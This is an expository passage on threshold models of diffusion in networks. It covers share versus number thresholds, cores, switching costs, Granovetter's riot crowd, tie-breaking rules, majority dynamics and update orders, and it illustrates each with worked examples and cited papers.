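In the games so far, a node loses something on each link to a B-user when it moves to A. That is not always so. Someone who joins a new messaging service and keeps the old one loses no contacts by joining, and pays only the trouble of running another service. Suppose that A-users gain a from each neighbour who also uses A, that using A costs c per period however many neighbours the node has, and that a node without A gets nothing from this game. With m neighbours on A, using it is worthwhile when ma − c ≥ 0, or

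m ≥ c/a.

If a = 3 and c = 4, the node needs two neighbours on A, whether it has five neighbours or fifty.

*Social Structure, Markets and Inequality* (Gagnon and Goyal, 2015) uses a payoff of this kind to describe exchange among people who know one another. One example is learning a communal language. In the model, people can also choose a market alternative whose value does not depend on their neighbours, such as buying a newspaper instead of relying on friends' posts for news. If the alternative is worth having, its net value adds to the cost of the network activity, and the requirement is still a fixed number of neighbours.

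*Dynamics of diffusion on monoplex and multiplex networks* (Kobayashi and Onaga, 2022) derives both threshold shares and threshold numbers from payoffs. In its coordination game, a node incurs a loss on every mismatched link, which gives the same share rule as the basic game with that loss in place of b. In its other game, a node incurs a single cost of acting that does not depend on its neighbours, so its degree drops out of the condition and the threshold is a number of neighbours.

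If the threshold is a share of neighbours, such as 2/5, a node with 20 neighbours needs eight A-users and a node with five needs two. If the threshold is instead two neighbours for both nodes, the node with 20 is easier to win over, because it is more likely to have two early adopters among its contacts.

The two rules also differ when a node gains a neighbour, since the new link can make it abandon A under a share rule but never under a number rule. Take a node that uses A and has two A-users among its five neighbours, again with a = 3 and b = 2. If it gains a sixth neighbour who uses B, its payoff from A is still 6 but its payoff from B rises to 8, so it goes back to B. Under a threshold of two neighbours, it would stay on A.

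Granovetter allowed thresholds to be either numbers or proportions and noted that the mathematics was the same in both cases. This holds in his basic model, where everybody watches the same crowd, but not when people have different numbers of neighbours.

### Cores and cohesive groups

The condition for a group to keep using A when nobody outside it does depends on the rule. If every node has a threshold of k neighbours, each member needs at least k neighbours inside the group. The largest group that meets this condition is the k-core of the network. It can be found by repeatedly deleting every node with fewer than k remaining links, along with its links, until no such nodes are left. Gagnon and Goyal illustrate this by removing nodes with four or fewer links until everyone left has at least five links to the others.

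This procedure has the same steps as myopic best response when everybody starts on A. Nodes with too few neighbours on A switch away from A first, which leaves some of their neighbours with too few, and so on. The nodes that remain form the largest group that can use A in any equilibrium.

Suppose Kim, Lee, Max and Noa form a ring. Noa is also friends with Oli, whose only other friend is Pia. With a threshold of two neighbours, Pia drops A first because she has only one friend. Oli then has only Noa on A and drops it too. The four people in the ring, who form the 2-core, each still have two neighbours on A and can keep it.

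With a threshold of 2/5, A can also survive at the other end of this network. Suppose only Oli and Pia use it. Half of Oli's friends and all of Pia's are in the pair, so the pair is 1/2-cohesive, which is above the threshold. Only one of Noa's three friends uses A, so Noa stays on B.

Langtry and colleagues show that the tests for cores and for cohesive groups are the same once the links are rescaled. They divide the weight of each of a node's links by the number of neighbours the node needs, without rounding that number. Every node then needs A-using neighbours with a total weight of at least 1, whatever its original threshold. At q = 2/5, Oli needs 0.8 neighbours, so each of his links has weight 1.25 for him. Pia needs 0.4, so her single link has weight 2.5. Both reach 1 within the pair and keep A. Noa needs 1.2, so her link to Oli has weight 0.83 for her, which is not enough. If everyone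 instead needs two neighbours, each link has weight 0.5, and neither Oli nor Pia reaches 1 within the pair.

The conversion works because a node's total weight inside a group is the share of its neighbours in the group divided by q, so the total is at least 1 exactly when the share is at least q. Langtry and colleagues state the result for the largest cohesive group. If every node has the same q, that group is the whole network, because it contains all of every node's neighbours. Rescaling is therefore more informative about smaller groups and about networks where thresholds differ.

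The same method gives the outcome when everybody starts on B and some nodes adopt A unprompted. Langtry and colleagues reverse the game and ask which nodes can keep using B. Suppose Pia has a standing benefit large enough to make her adopt A alone. Oli then has one A-user among his two friends and follows. Noa keeps B because two of her three friends use B, and she would switch only if that number fell to 1.8 or below. The ring stays on B. It is also an equilibrium for everyone in the network to use A, but people who react myopically never reach it from this start.

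### A cost of switching

A person who changes programs has to learn the new one and convert old files, and pays this only when changing. Let c now be a one-off cost of switching in either direction, which a myopic node compares with one period's payoffs. A B-user moves to A when pda − c ≥ (1 − p)db, or

p ≥ (b + c/d)/(a + b).

An A-user goes back to B when (1 − p)db − c is greater than pda, or

p < (b − c/d)/(a + b).

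Between these two shares, the node keeps its current convention. Two nodes with identical payoffs and neighbours can therefore make different choices if they started with different conventions.

For example, let d = 5, a = 3, b = 2 and c = 1. A B-user switches to A if the share of its neighbours using A is at least (2 + 0.2)/5 = 0.44, or 2.2 neighbours, so it needs three. An A-user keeps A if that share is at least (2 − 0.2)/5 = 0.36, or 1.8 neighbours, so it returns to B only if fewer than two neighbours use A. If exactly two do, both conventions give a payoff of 6 before the switching cost, and that cost is a reason for the node to keep its current convention.

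The band between the two thresholds is 2c/(a + b) neighbours wide at every degree, or 0.4 in this example. It affects behaviour only if a whole number falls inside it. For a node with four neighbours, the thresholds are 1.8 for adopting A and 1.4 for returning to B. The node adopts A when two neighbours use it and returns to B when only one does, just as it would without a switching cost. Raising c to 5 widens the band to two neighbours. A node with five neighbours then adopts A when three of them use it and returns to B only when none do.

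These figures depend on how far ahead the node looks. If it expected its neighbours to keep their present actions for ten periods, it could spread the cost over all ten, so a cost of 1 would affect its choice only as much as a cost of 0.1 affects a myopic node's.

In *Percolate or die*, Roca, Draief and Helbing (2011) studied how switching costs affect competition between two options. They averaged payoffs over neighbours, so the effect of a switching cost does not shrink with degree. In one set of simulations, each of 10,000 people had nine neighbours, both options had a maximum payoff of 0.5, and the switching cost was 0.25. People kept their option if at least three neighbours shared it, so a B-user switched only when at least seven neighbours used A.

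If everybody reacted to the overall shares in the population, both options would persist from any starting point where B had between 25% and 75% of users. In the simulations, both persisted only when B started with about 36% to 64%. When people respond to nine neighbours each, some B-users have very few B-using neighbours by chance, even if B is fairly common overall. When they switch, other B-users are left with fewer B-using neighbours and may switch too, so a minority option can collapse.

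### Neighbours who count for more

Most people care more about matching a close collaborator than matching an occasional correspondent. In Young's model, every link has a weight, which can represent the importance of the neighbour or the probability of meeting them. With no standing benefit, a node adopts A when its A-using neighbours account for at least a share q of its total link weight. If one colleague has weight 3 and four others have weight 1 each, the total is 7, and at q = 2/5 the node needs a weight of 2.8. The close colleague alone is enough, while it would take three of the others.

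Granovetter used weights to account for friendship in a crowd. Suppose a person with a threshold of 50% is in a crowd of 100 where 48 people have joined a riot. If everyone counts equally, the person does not join. But if the person has 20 friends there, 15 of them rioting, and each friend counts twice, the rioters' weight is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so the person joins.

Adam, Dahleh and Ozdaglar (2012), in *On Threshold Models over Finite Networks*, also let a node put weight on its own previous action, as if it were one of its own neighbours. This works like a switching cost: with a weight of w on itself, a B-user that changes to A gives up bw, and an A-user that changes to B gives up aw. In the game with a = 3 and b = 2, a node with five neighbours that counts itself as a sixth adopts A when at least three neighbours use A and returns to B when fewer than two do. These whole-number thresholds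 are the same as with the switching cost of 1, although the implied costs are 2 for leaving B and 3 for leaving A. This kind of habit is therefore stronger for people who use the more valuable convention.

### Different thresholds for different nodes

Payoffs can also differ between nodes, since one writer may need the new program's features and another may never use them. Each node i therefore has its own threshold qᵢ. Adam and colleagues use a rule under which a node keeps the old action at a tie, so it switches when strictly more than qᵢd neighbours have switched. They show that a suitable whole number can replace qᵢd for every node without changing any node's behaviour. For example, nodes with thresholds of 0.35 and 0.45 behave identically if each has four neighbours, because each switches once two neighbours have switched.

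The reverse does not hold. A node whose number is 0 uses A even when none of its neighbours do. Gains from matching cannot produce that behaviour, which requires something like a standing benefit.

When people prefer different conventions, they may never settle on one. In *Heterogeneity in preferences and behavior in threshold models*, Neary and Newton (2017) identified a class of networks in which such differences nearly always lead to different behaviour once the network is large enough, however weak the preferences are. In their model, players revise their choices one at a time and occasionally make mistakes.

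Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues (2025), in *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?*, measured how much people's thresholds vary. They offered 399 participants a choice between a guaranteed 100 points and a draw from an urn that paid either 300 points or nothing. Each participant decided separately for the cases in which none, one, two, three or all four of their peers had chosen the urn. In 92.9% of response patterns, the participant never switched from the urn to the guaranteed points as the number of peers choosing the urn rose, so a threshold could describe the answers.

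When participants could see that 90% of the balls were winning, those who adopted had an average threshold of 0.30 peers. When 50% were winning, the average was 1.83. Thresholds also varied widely between participants facing the same urn. The experiment is weaker evidence about coordination games, because nobody's points depended on matching a peer. It also can't separate thresholds based on the number of peers from those based on the share of peers, because everyone had four peers.

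### Granovetter's crowd

Granovetter's best-known example shows how much can depend on the threshold of one person. A hundred people stand in a square, one at each threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, the person with threshold 2 sees two and joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody joins because everybody else needs to see at least two rioters. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51.

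Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give the general condition for everybody in a group of N people to join in. For every number L from 0 to N − 1, more than L people must have a threshold of L or less. The changed crowd fails at L = 1, where only one person qualifies. If instead the person with threshold 50 in the original crowd needed 51, the condition would fail at L = 50 and the riot would stop at 50 people.

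Friendships can also break the chain. Suppose everybody in the original crowd has 20 friends who count double, and thresholds are percentages. If the person with threshold 1% is not a friend of the first rioter, that rioter makes up only 1/120 of the total weight they see, or 0.8%, and nobody else joins. When Granovetter simulated this crowd with various numbers of friends and weights, the most common outcome for most combinations was a single rioter.

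Chance in who turns up can also change the outcome. Granovetter imagined a city where 1% of people have each threshold from 0% to 99%, and drew crowds of 100 from it at random. He calculated that just over half of these crowds would have one rioter or none. Two cities with the same mix of people could therefore have very different histories of rioting.

His other example uses bell-shaped distributions of thresholds with an average of 25. When the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds vary, is below about 12.2, at most about six people riot. Just above that value, almost all 100 do, because more people have very low thresholds. At a standard deviation of 12, slightly fewer than five people have a threshold of 5 or less, so the riot cannot grow beyond about that size. At 13, about six people do, which is enough for the riot to keep growing.

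Macy and Evtushenko add the example of a crowd in which everybody would join a riot after seeing one other person do so, but nobody will go first. Nobody riots, even though the average threshold is 1, far below the 49.5 of Granovetter's original crowd.

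## What a node does when it is indifferent

When both conventions give a node the same payoff, a model of myopic best response needs a tie-breaking rule to determine the node's choice. Many papers state their rule in a sentence without discussing it further, but on some networks this rule alone determines whether a new convention reaches every node or dies out immediately.

### When ties occur

Let m be the number of a node's neighbours that use A. The node is indifferent when m = qd, so this can happen only at degrees d where qd is a whole number.

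If q is a fraction r/s in lowest terms, qd is whole only when d is a multiple of s. At q = 2/5, a node can be indifferent only if its degree is 5, 10, 15 and so on. At q = 1/2, its degree must be even. If q is irrational, qd is never whole, so no node is ever indifferent.

A tiny change in payoffs can remove nearly all cases of indifference. If a is 3.01 instead of 3, q becomes 200/501, and only a node with at least 501 neighbours can be indifferent.

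Even when a node's degree makes a tie possible, a tie occurs only if exactly the right number of neighbours use A. If q = 1/2 and each neighbour is equally likely to use A or B, independently of the others, a node with two neighbours is at a tie half the time. The chance is 37.5% with four neighbours, 27% with eight, and 8% with a hundred.

### Four tie-breaking rules

Four rules are common. They differ only in the middle column:

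| Rule | m < qd | m = qd | m > qd |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adopt-new | B | A | A |
| Keep-old | B | B | A |
| Stay | B | present action | A |
| Coin-flip | B | A or B, each with probability 1/2 | A |

Rendsvig (2017), in *Diffusion, Influence and Best-Response Dynamics in Networks*, writes two popular update rules as operations on sets. Let S(t) be the set of nodes that use A in period t, and let pᵢ(t) be the share of node i's neighbours in that set. One rule is

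S(t+1) = S(t) ∪ {i : pᵢ(t) ≥ q},

so the next set of A-users contains all the present ones plus every node at or above the threshold. The other is

S(t+1) = {i : pᵢ(t) > q} ∪ {i : pᵢ(t) = q and i is in S(t)},

which is the stay rule.

Under the formula with ≥, an indifferent node adopts A, and no node ever drops A, so in a finite network the set of A-users eventually stops changing. Rendsvig notes that this matches best response with adopt-new if some seeds always use A, even when A is a bad choice for them. The match also requires every other node to start on B. Under these conditions, the number of A-users around a node never falls, so a node that has adopted A never has a reason to switch back.

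Under the stay formula, nodes can return to B, so the network may never settle. In Rendsvig's example, with five nodes and a threshold of 1/4, the pattern loops under the stay formula and settles under the other. The formulas differ both in how they treat ties and in whether nodes can drop A, and only the second difference causes the loops. If two linked nodes start on different conventions and revise at the same time, they swap conventions forever under all four tie-breaking rules, because neither is ever at a tie.

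Rendsvig also counts 27 possible rules, since a node can be above, at or below its threshold, and in each case it can adopt A, drop A or do nothing. Only adopt-new, stay and keep-old describe best response in a coordination game. Coin-flip is not among them because Rendsvig considers only rules without chance. Rendsvig cites Morris for best response with the stay rule, but Morris assumes adopt-new.

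### Tie-breaking rules as small changes to the game

Adopt-new gives the same behaviour as a slightly lower threshold with no ties. Suppose the threshold is q = r/s and no node has more than M neighbours. If m of a node's d neighbours use A and m/d is not equal to q, the two differ by |rd − sm|/(sd). The numerator is a nonzero whole number, so the difference is at least 1/(sd), which is at least 1/(sM). Lowering q by less than 1/(sM) therefore turns every tie into a strict preference for A and changes no other choice.

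For q = 2/5 and at most ten neighbours, the limit is 1/50. Raising a from 3 to 3.1 lowers q by about 0.008, well within that limit. A node with five neighbours then needs 1.96 A-users instead of 2, so two are enough. Similarly, keep-old is equivalent to a slightly higher threshold. With a back at 3, raising b from 2 to 2.1 lifts the requirement at five neighbours to 2.06, so the node needs three.

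Stay is equivalent to putting a small weight on a node's own current action. With a = 3 and b = 2, the sums a node compares are whole numbers, so unequal sums differ by at least 1. A weight below 1/3 adds less than 1 to either sum, so it breaks ties in favour of the current action and affects nothing else. A switching cost below 1 has the same effect.

Coin-flip does not correspond to any small change in payoffs. Such a change would tilt a node the same way whenever it was in the same position, while a node that flips a coin may choose A today and B tomorrow. The rule comes instead from small random errors. Under logit response, a node whose payoff from A exceeds its payoff from B by Δ chooses A with probability

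1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)),

where β measures how sensitive it is to payoffs. As β grows without limit, this probability goes to 1 if Δ is positive and to 0 if Δ is negative. At Δ = 0 it is 1/2 for every β. Physicists know the process from models of magnets, in which atoms tend to line up with their neighbours. Eckner and Newman (2019), in *Fixation to Consensus on Tree-related Graphs*, describe majority-following with fair coins at ties as the limit of such a model at zero temperature, where random errors vanish.

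### A ring of twelve nodes

Twelve nodes, numbered 1 to 12, form a ring, so each has two neighbours. The two conventions are equally good, so q = 1/2, and a node is at a tie whenever exactly one neighbour uses A. Nodes 1 and 2 start on A as free seeds, meaning they revise like every other node. At the start, nodes 1, 2, 3 and 12 are at a tie, and the other eight stay on B because both their neighbours use B.

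Under adopt-new, all four choose A, so the run of A-users grows from two to four. Because the ends of the longer run are in the same position as before, the run grows by one node on each side every period. If all nodes revise together, it reaches 6, 8, 10 and then 12 nodes, so everyone uses A after five periods.

Under keep-old, the same four nodes choose B. Both seeds give up A in the first step and the new convention is gone.

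Under stay, the four nodes keep what they have. The two seeds remain on A for ever, and nobody joins them.

Under the coin-flip rule, the result is random. Suppose one randomly picked node revises at each step and the run contains k A-users. For k between 2 and 10, four nodes are at a tie: the A-user at each end and the B-user just beyond each end. Each is equally likely to be picked and, if picked, switches with probability 1/2, so the run is as likely to gain a node as to lose one. At k = 1, the lone A-user has two B neighbours and switches to B for certain if picked, while each of those neighbours switches to A with probability 1/2 if picked. The chances of gaining and losing a node are again equal, and the same holds at k = 11 with the conventions exchanged. The run can't split, because a node inside it has two A neighbours and so keeps A.

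Let P(k) be the probability that everyone ends up on A. Since the next change is equally likely to go either way,

P(k) = ½P(k − 1) + ½P(k + 1).

P(k) is thus halfway between its two neighbouring values, so it rises in equal steps from P(0) = 0 to P(12) = 1, which gives P(k) = k/12. Two seeds therefore succeed with probability 2/12, or 1/6. From two seeds, it takes an average of k(12 − k) = 20 changes of action for all the nodes to reach the same action, whether old or new. Only one revision in six leads to a change, so this takes 120 revisions on average, or ten per node.

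The odds change if all nodes revise together and flip coins at ties. Odd-numbered nodes then respond only to even-numbered nodes, and vice versa, so the ring contains two separate processes. Each begins with one A-user among six nodes, keeps the same number on average, and ends with six or none, so the chance of six is 1/6. The whole ring adopts A with probability 1/36 and B with probability 25/36. In the other 10/36 of cases, A-users and B-users end up alternating around the ring, and every node switches in every period.

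Fixed seeds, who never revise, change some of these outcomes:

| Rule | Free seeds | Fixed seeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adopt-new | everyone on A after five steps | everyone on A after five steps |
| Keep-old | everyone on B after one step | only the seeds on A |
| Stay | only the seeds on A | only the seeds on A |
| Coin-flip, one node at a time | everyone on A with probability 1/6, otherwise everyone on B | everyone on A sooner or later |

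With fixed seeds, the coin-flip rule leads to A with certainty because the run of A-users cannot shrink below the two seeds, while B-users can disappear and cannot return. A few stubborn users therefore help a new convention much more when indifferent people choose at random than when they keep their current convention.

### When the tie-breaking rule does not matter

Morris writes that the tie-breaking rule affects his results only at "non-generic" values of q, which payoffs would produce only by coincidence. Each node in his networks has at most M neighbours, so the shares it can observe are fractions with a denominator of at most M. If q is not one of these fractions, no node is ever at a tie, and the four rules produce identical behaviour in every period. On the ring, the only such fraction strictly between 0 and 1 is 1/2. At q = 0.49 everyone adopts A in five steps under every rule,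 and at q = 0.51 both seeds give up A in one step.

Morris also has a stronger result, which covers most of the special values. The contagion threshold is the largest q at which A can spread from some finite group to everyone in an infinite network. He shows that some finite group can spread A to everyone if q is below this threshold, and that none can if q is above it. Both results hold however ties are broken and in whatever order nodes revise, provided that every node gets enough chances to revise.

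If q is below the contagion threshold, A can spread at any q′ between the two, so each node in turn comes to have at least a share q′ of its neighbours on A. That share is strictly more than q, so at q each of these nodes strictly prefers A, and ties play no part. If q is above the contagion threshold, A fails to spread even under adopt-new, the rule most favourable to it.

The exception is when q exactly equals the contagion threshold, where Morris says that contagion is "sensitive to fine details of the best response dynamic". This includes the simplest example in the literature, two equally good conventions on an infinite line, where q and the contagion threshold are both 1/2. A spreads along the whole line under adopt-new and never spreads under keep-old or stay. Under coin-flip with k free seeds, A takes over a ring of n nodes with probability k/n, which shrinks to zero as the ring grows,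 and on the infinite line A is certain to die out.

Morris's result covers whether some finite group can convert everyone, but not how far A spreads from particular seeds. That spread can depend heavily on the tie-breaking rule at any q that allows ties. For example, an infinite square grid where each node has four neighbours has a contagion threshold of 1/4, so at q = 1/2 no finite group can convert everyone. If ten fixed seeds lie along a diagonal, the nodes on either side of the diagonal each touch two seeds, so they are at a tie. Under adopt-new they choose A, which puts the next nodes out at a tie, and so on until A fills a square of 100 nodes. It stops there because a node outside the square touches at most one A-user. Under keep-old or stay, only the ten seeds ever use A.

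Adam and colleagues let indifferent nodes choose the old action and say that this "does not affect the behavior of the dynamics whatsoever". That is right about their general theorems but wrong if read literally, since the ring ends up entirely on A under adopt-new and entirely on B under keep-old. The theorems hold for every assignment of whole-number thresholds to nodes, and both rules amount to such thresholds. On the ring, a node needs one neighbour on A under adopt-new and two under keep-old. They prove that when all nodes revise together, the network reaches a fixed pattern or a cycle of two patterns within a constant times n² steps, where n is the number of nodes.

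Adam and colleagues extend the result on cycles to nodes that put weight on their own past action, so it also applies to the stay rule. It does not apply to the coin-flip rule, where the same pattern can lead to different next patterns.

They also point out that their choice of tie-breaking rule matters when they ask how high the nodes' thresholds must be for a network to return to the old action after some nodes have started using the new one. If ties go to the old action, a node with a threshold of 1 never chooses the new one, so high enough thresholds always bring the network back. If ties go to the new action, a node with a threshold of 1 still chooses it when all its neighbours use it, so a network that started entirely on the new action would not return at any thresholds up to 1.

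### Ties in majority dynamics

Ties are probably rare in daily life, since two programs are seldom worth exactly the same to anyone. They are common in laboratory experiments, where the experimenter sets the payoffs, and in theoretical work on equally good options. When q = 1/2, best response means doing what most of one's neighbours do. This process, called majority dynamics, has a large literature. Much of that work uses rings and square grids, where every node has an even number of neighbours and so can face a tie.

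The survey *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) describes several rules for ties. In a model by the physicist Serge Galam, people meet in groups, and a group that splits evenly on a reform rejects it because of a bias towards the status quo (the keep-old rule). In the standard majority model, a node at a tie keeps its current state, and in the random majority model it picks either state with equal probability. *Best response dynamics on random graphs* (2020) connects the majority model with the stay rule to games by treating it as a special case of best response.

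Zehmakan (2023), in *Random Majority Opinion Diffusion*, compared indifferent nodes keeping their current convention (stay) with indifferent nodes choosing at random (coin-flip) when all nodes revise together. On a ring of n nodes, the process settles within about n/2 rounds under stay, but can take a number of rounds proportional to n² under coin-flip. On any network, the number of rounds under stay is at most proportional to the number of links, while on some networks the expected number under coin-flip grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

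The rules also differ in which patterns can last. On a ring of n nodes at q = 1/2, a pattern is an equilibrium if every node has at least one neighbour using the same convention. Zehmakan proved that the number of these patterns grows like φⁿ, where φ ≈ 1.618 is the golden ratio. A ring of twelve nodes has 324. Under stay, all 324 persist once reached. Under each of the other three rules, only two persist, everyone on A and everyone on B, because any mixed equilibrium contains nodes at a tie. Of the four rules, only stay therefore allows different conventions to coexist on a ring, though the payoffs are identical.

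Suppose now that each node on a long ring starts on A with probability p. Zehmakan found that the expected final share of A-users under coin-flip is p. At p = 1/6, that average combines a few rings on which A spreads widely with many on which it vanishes. Under stay, the expected final share is

(2p² − p³)/(1 − p + p²),

which is about 6% at p = 1/6. An isolated A-user has two neighbours on B and usually gives up, while two adjacent A-users hold on. A minority convention therefore tends to shrink under stay but almost always leaves some users behind.

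Zehmakan also asked how many nodes must start on A to guarantee that every node ends up on A, whatever the others start on. On the ring of twelve, it takes seven nodes under stay and all twelve under coin-flip, but two adjacent nodes are enough under adopt-new.

The contrast is sharper on a square grid. Gärtner and Zehmakan (2017), in *(Biased) Majority Rule Cellular Automata*, studied an n by n grid that wraps around at the edges, so every node has four neighbours. Each node starts on A at random with the same probability, and all nodes revise at the same time. Under the stay rule, both conventions survive unless one starts with a share well below 1/√n. Under the adopt-new rule, A takes over the whole grid if its starting share is well above 1/√(log n), a threshold that tends to zero as the grid grows.

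The figure for stay arises because a two-by-two block of nodes on the same convention never switches. Each node has two of its four neighbours inside the block, so it is never worse than indifferent. If B starts with a share r, the grid contains about n²r⁴ such blocks of B-users, which is less than one when r is below 1/√n. On a grid of a million nodes, where n = 1,000, A would need a starting share of about 97% to have a fair chance of displacing B completely. Under adopt-new, these blocks do not protect B, because a node at the corner of a block has two neighbours on A and switches.

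Gärtner and Zehmakan conclude that under adopt-new A can win from a starting share very close to zero. This holds only for enormous grids, because 1/√(log n) falls very slowly. It is still about 0.38 on a grid of a million nodes and 0.27 on one of a trillion. These numbers are not predictions of the critical share, since the theorem gives only its order of magnitude.

Eckner and Newman describe earlier work on the coin-flip rule on an infinite square grid, where nodes revise one at a time at random moments. If half of the nodes start on each convention, every node keeps switching forever. On networks where every node has an odd number of neighbours, each node eventually settles. Eckner and Newman also report that, on the infinite grid, everyone ends up on A if the starting share of A is close enough to 1. Under the stay rule this is impossible for any share below 1, because an infinite grid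 always contains some two-by-two blocks of B-users, who never switch.

A change of rule does not always matter so much. Eckner and Newman's own theorem covers infinite trees in which every node has at least three neighbours, and stacks of such trees. There too, everyone ends up on A if its starting share is high enough, and they show that this remains true if indifferent nodes stay put or flip a biased coin. With a high enough starting share, these networks contain large structures of A-users whose members each have a clear majority of neighbours on A, and these structures lead everyone to A whatever indifferent nodes do.

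Ties also matter less when nodes have many neighbours. In *Majority dynamics on random graphs*, Chellig and Fountoulakis (2025) studied three or more options on random networks in which any two nodes are linked with the same probability. They broke ties at random and showed that few nodes face a tie in the first round. If the average degree is much larger than n^(2/3), all nodes agree within three rounds with high probability.

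### Ways to avoid ties

A modeller can keep results from depending on a tie-breaking rule by choosing a network where ties cannot occur. At q = 1/2, it is enough for every node to have an odd degree. *Dynamic monopolies of constant size* describes arbitrarily large networks in which a group of fixed size can bring everyone to its own opinion. The result also holds in a version the paper constructs with only odd degrees, so it does not depend on how ties are treated.

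But changing the degrees can also change the result. If each node on the ring of twelve gets a third link, to the node directly opposite, ties disappear at q = 1/2. Each of the two seeds now has one A-user among three neighbours, so both drop A in the first step. The outcome is the same as under keep-old.

Mossel, Neeman and Tamuz (2012), in *Majority Dynamics and Aggregation of Information in Social Networks*, avoid ties by making each node's number of neighbours odd. If the number is even, they add the node to its own list of neighbours, or remove it if it is already there. Adding the node has the same effect as the stay rule, under which a tied node keeps its present action. When the number of neighbours d is even, the numbers on A and B are either equal or at least two apart, so one extra vote for the present action can change the outcome only in a tie.

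Another method is to give the links slightly different weights, so that no group of neighbours accounts for exactly the share q of the total weight. A node with four neighbours of weights 1, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.04 is never indifferent at q = 1/2, because no two of the weights have the same sum as the other two. On the ring, each node then copies the neighbour on its heavier link whenever its neighbours disagree. If the link between the two seeds is heavier than the links on either side, both keep A. A then spreads outwards on each side until the next node's outward link is heavier than its inward link. With small random differences in weight, that usually happens within a few nodes.

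Small differences in taste also remove ties. When its neighbours are evenly split, a node that slightly prefers A for its own sake chooses A, and one that slightly prefers B chooses B, so some nodes in effect follow the adopt-new rule and others follow keep-old. On the ring, A then spreads in each direction from seeds that slightly prefer it until it reaches a node that slightly prefers B.

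## Who revises when

Two linked nodes that start on different conventions swap them forever if they always revise at the same moment. If either revises alone, it copies the other and neither switches again. The payoffs are the same in both cases, so a best-response model also needs a rule for who revises when.

### One node at a time

If a single node revises at each step, the process eventually stops on any finite network where influence runs both ways along each link. This holds even though a node's switch changes its neighbours' payoffs, and they may then switch and give it a reason to switch back. The proof uses a potential, one number for the whole network that rises whenever a single node makes a profitable switch.

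Let node i have threshold qᵢ and degree dᵢ. The potential of a pattern of actions is

P = (number of links between two A-users) − (sum of qᵢdᵢ over all A-users).

When a node with m neighbours on A moves from B to A, it adds m to the number of links between A-users and qᵢdᵢ to the sum. P therefore changes by m − qᵢdᵢ, which is positive exactly when the share of the node's neighbours on A is above its threshold. A move from A to B changes P by qᵢdᵢ − m, which is positive exactly when that share is below the threshold. In both cases the change in P equals the node's gain in payoff divided by a + b.

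A finite network has a finite number of patterns of choices. Since the potential P rises with every profitable switch, no pattern can recur, so the switching must end. If every node keeps getting turns, it ends at an equilibrium. This holds for any order of turns, even one chosen to keep the network from settling. It also holds when thresholds differ between nodes, because each node's own threshold enters P.

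The potential also limits the number of switches. If ties cannot occur, replacing each qᵢdᵢ with the midpoint between the whole numbers on either side of it changes no node's behavior. After the replacement, each switch raises P by at least 1/2, and P always lies between −L and L, where L is the number of links. The nodes can therefore make at most 4L switches in total, or 48 on a ring of twelve nodes.

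A rising potential does not mean people are becoming better off. In the stag hunt, where the threshold for stag is 3/4, a ring of n hunters has a potential of n − 1.5n = −n/2 when everybody hunts stag and 0 when everybody hunts hare, although each hunter earns more when everybody hunts stag. The potential matters again when nodes sometimes make mistakes.

At a tie, a switch leaves P unchanged. The process still settles if indifferent nodes follow a consistent rule, but a node that breaks ties by coin flip can keep switching forever if it has two neighbours, one that always plays A and one that always plays B.

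Ramazi, Riehl and Cao (2016), in *Networks of conforming or nonconforming individuals tend to reach satisfactory decisions*, proved that threshold-following nodes reach an equilibrium with probability one on every network and for every distribution of thresholds. They proved the same for networks in which every node wants to differ from its neighbours. A network that mixes the two kinds of node may never reach equilibrium. For example, if one of two linked nodes wants to match and the other wants to differ, one of them is always dissatisfied.

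Some revision orders bring the network to rest much faster than others. Alon showed in *Asynchronous threshold networks* that when nodes follow the majority of their neighbours, there is always an order that brings the network to rest with no node revising more than once. An organiser who knew the network and could choose the order would therefore need at most n revisions for n nodes.

A network can have a great many equilibria, so which one it reaches is a separate question. *Behavioral alignment in social networks* (Xia, McAvoy and Su, 2025) gives the example of a chain of hubs, each with its own m contacts who know nobody else. The two end hubs have one extra contact each. If the threshold lies between 2/(m + 2) and m/(m + 2), each hub and its contacts can keep either convention, whatever the neighbouring hubs do. With ten hubs and m = 3, the network has 42 people and, at a threshold of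 1/2, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equilibria. Xia and colleagues also found that networks take longer to settle when people are further apart on average.

### All nodes at once

When all nodes revise at the same time, play may never settle. Morris gives the example of an infinite line on which odd-numbered nodes use A and even-numbered nodes use B. Both neighbours of every node use the other convention, so every node gains by switching, for any q between 0 and 1. After they all switch, each node again differs from both its neighbours, so the whole line alternates for ever.

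The potential does not rule this out, because it only tracks switches made one at a time. Take two linked nodes with q = 1/2, one on A and one on B, so P = −1/2. If either node switched alone, P would rise to 0. When both switch at once, there is still one A-user and no link between A-users, so P stays at −1/2.

Around 1980 the mathematicians Eric Goles and J. Olivos proved that on any finite network with two-way links, every run of simultaneous updating eventually either settles into a fixed pattern or alternates between two patterns. Gärtner and Zehmakan credit Poljak and Sura with an independent proof.

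Adam and colleagues reduce the argument to the case where one node revises at a time by doubling the network. They give every node an odd copy, which carries its action in odd periods, and an even copy, which carries its action in even periods. They link the odd copy of i to the even copy of j whenever i and j are neighbours. The odd and even copies then take turns responding to each other. No two odd copies are linked, so it makes no difference whether they revise together or in turn, and every profitable switch raises the doubled network's potential.

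In terms of the original network, this potential is an energy that links two successive periods:

E(t) = (number of ordered pairs of neighbours i, j with i on A in period t and j on A in period t − 1) − (sum of qᵢdᵢ over the A-users of period t) − (the same sum for period t − 1).

E rises whenever any node's action differs from its action two periods earlier. Since E has only finitely many possible values, these differences must eventually stop. Each node then takes one action in all odd periods and one in all even periods. If every node's two actions are the same, the pattern is fixed. Otherwise, the network alternates between two patterns. For the pair that swaps forever, the doubled network consists of two separate pairs, one settled on A and the other on B.

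*Majority Dynamics and the Retention of Information* (2013) extends the result for majority-following to infinite networks that do not spread out too fast. It weights the links so that their total weight is finite, because a potential that counted every link equally could be infinite.

### How long settling takes

The energy also limits how long simultaneous updating can take. Until the network settles, at least one copy in the doubled network switches in every period, and each switch raises E by at least a fixed amount. The number of periods is therefore at most proportional to the number of links. A network of n nodes has at most n(n − 1)/2 links, so the number of periods is at most a constant times n², which is the general bound of Adam and colleagues. They also proved that trees and rings with an even number of nodes take at most n periods.

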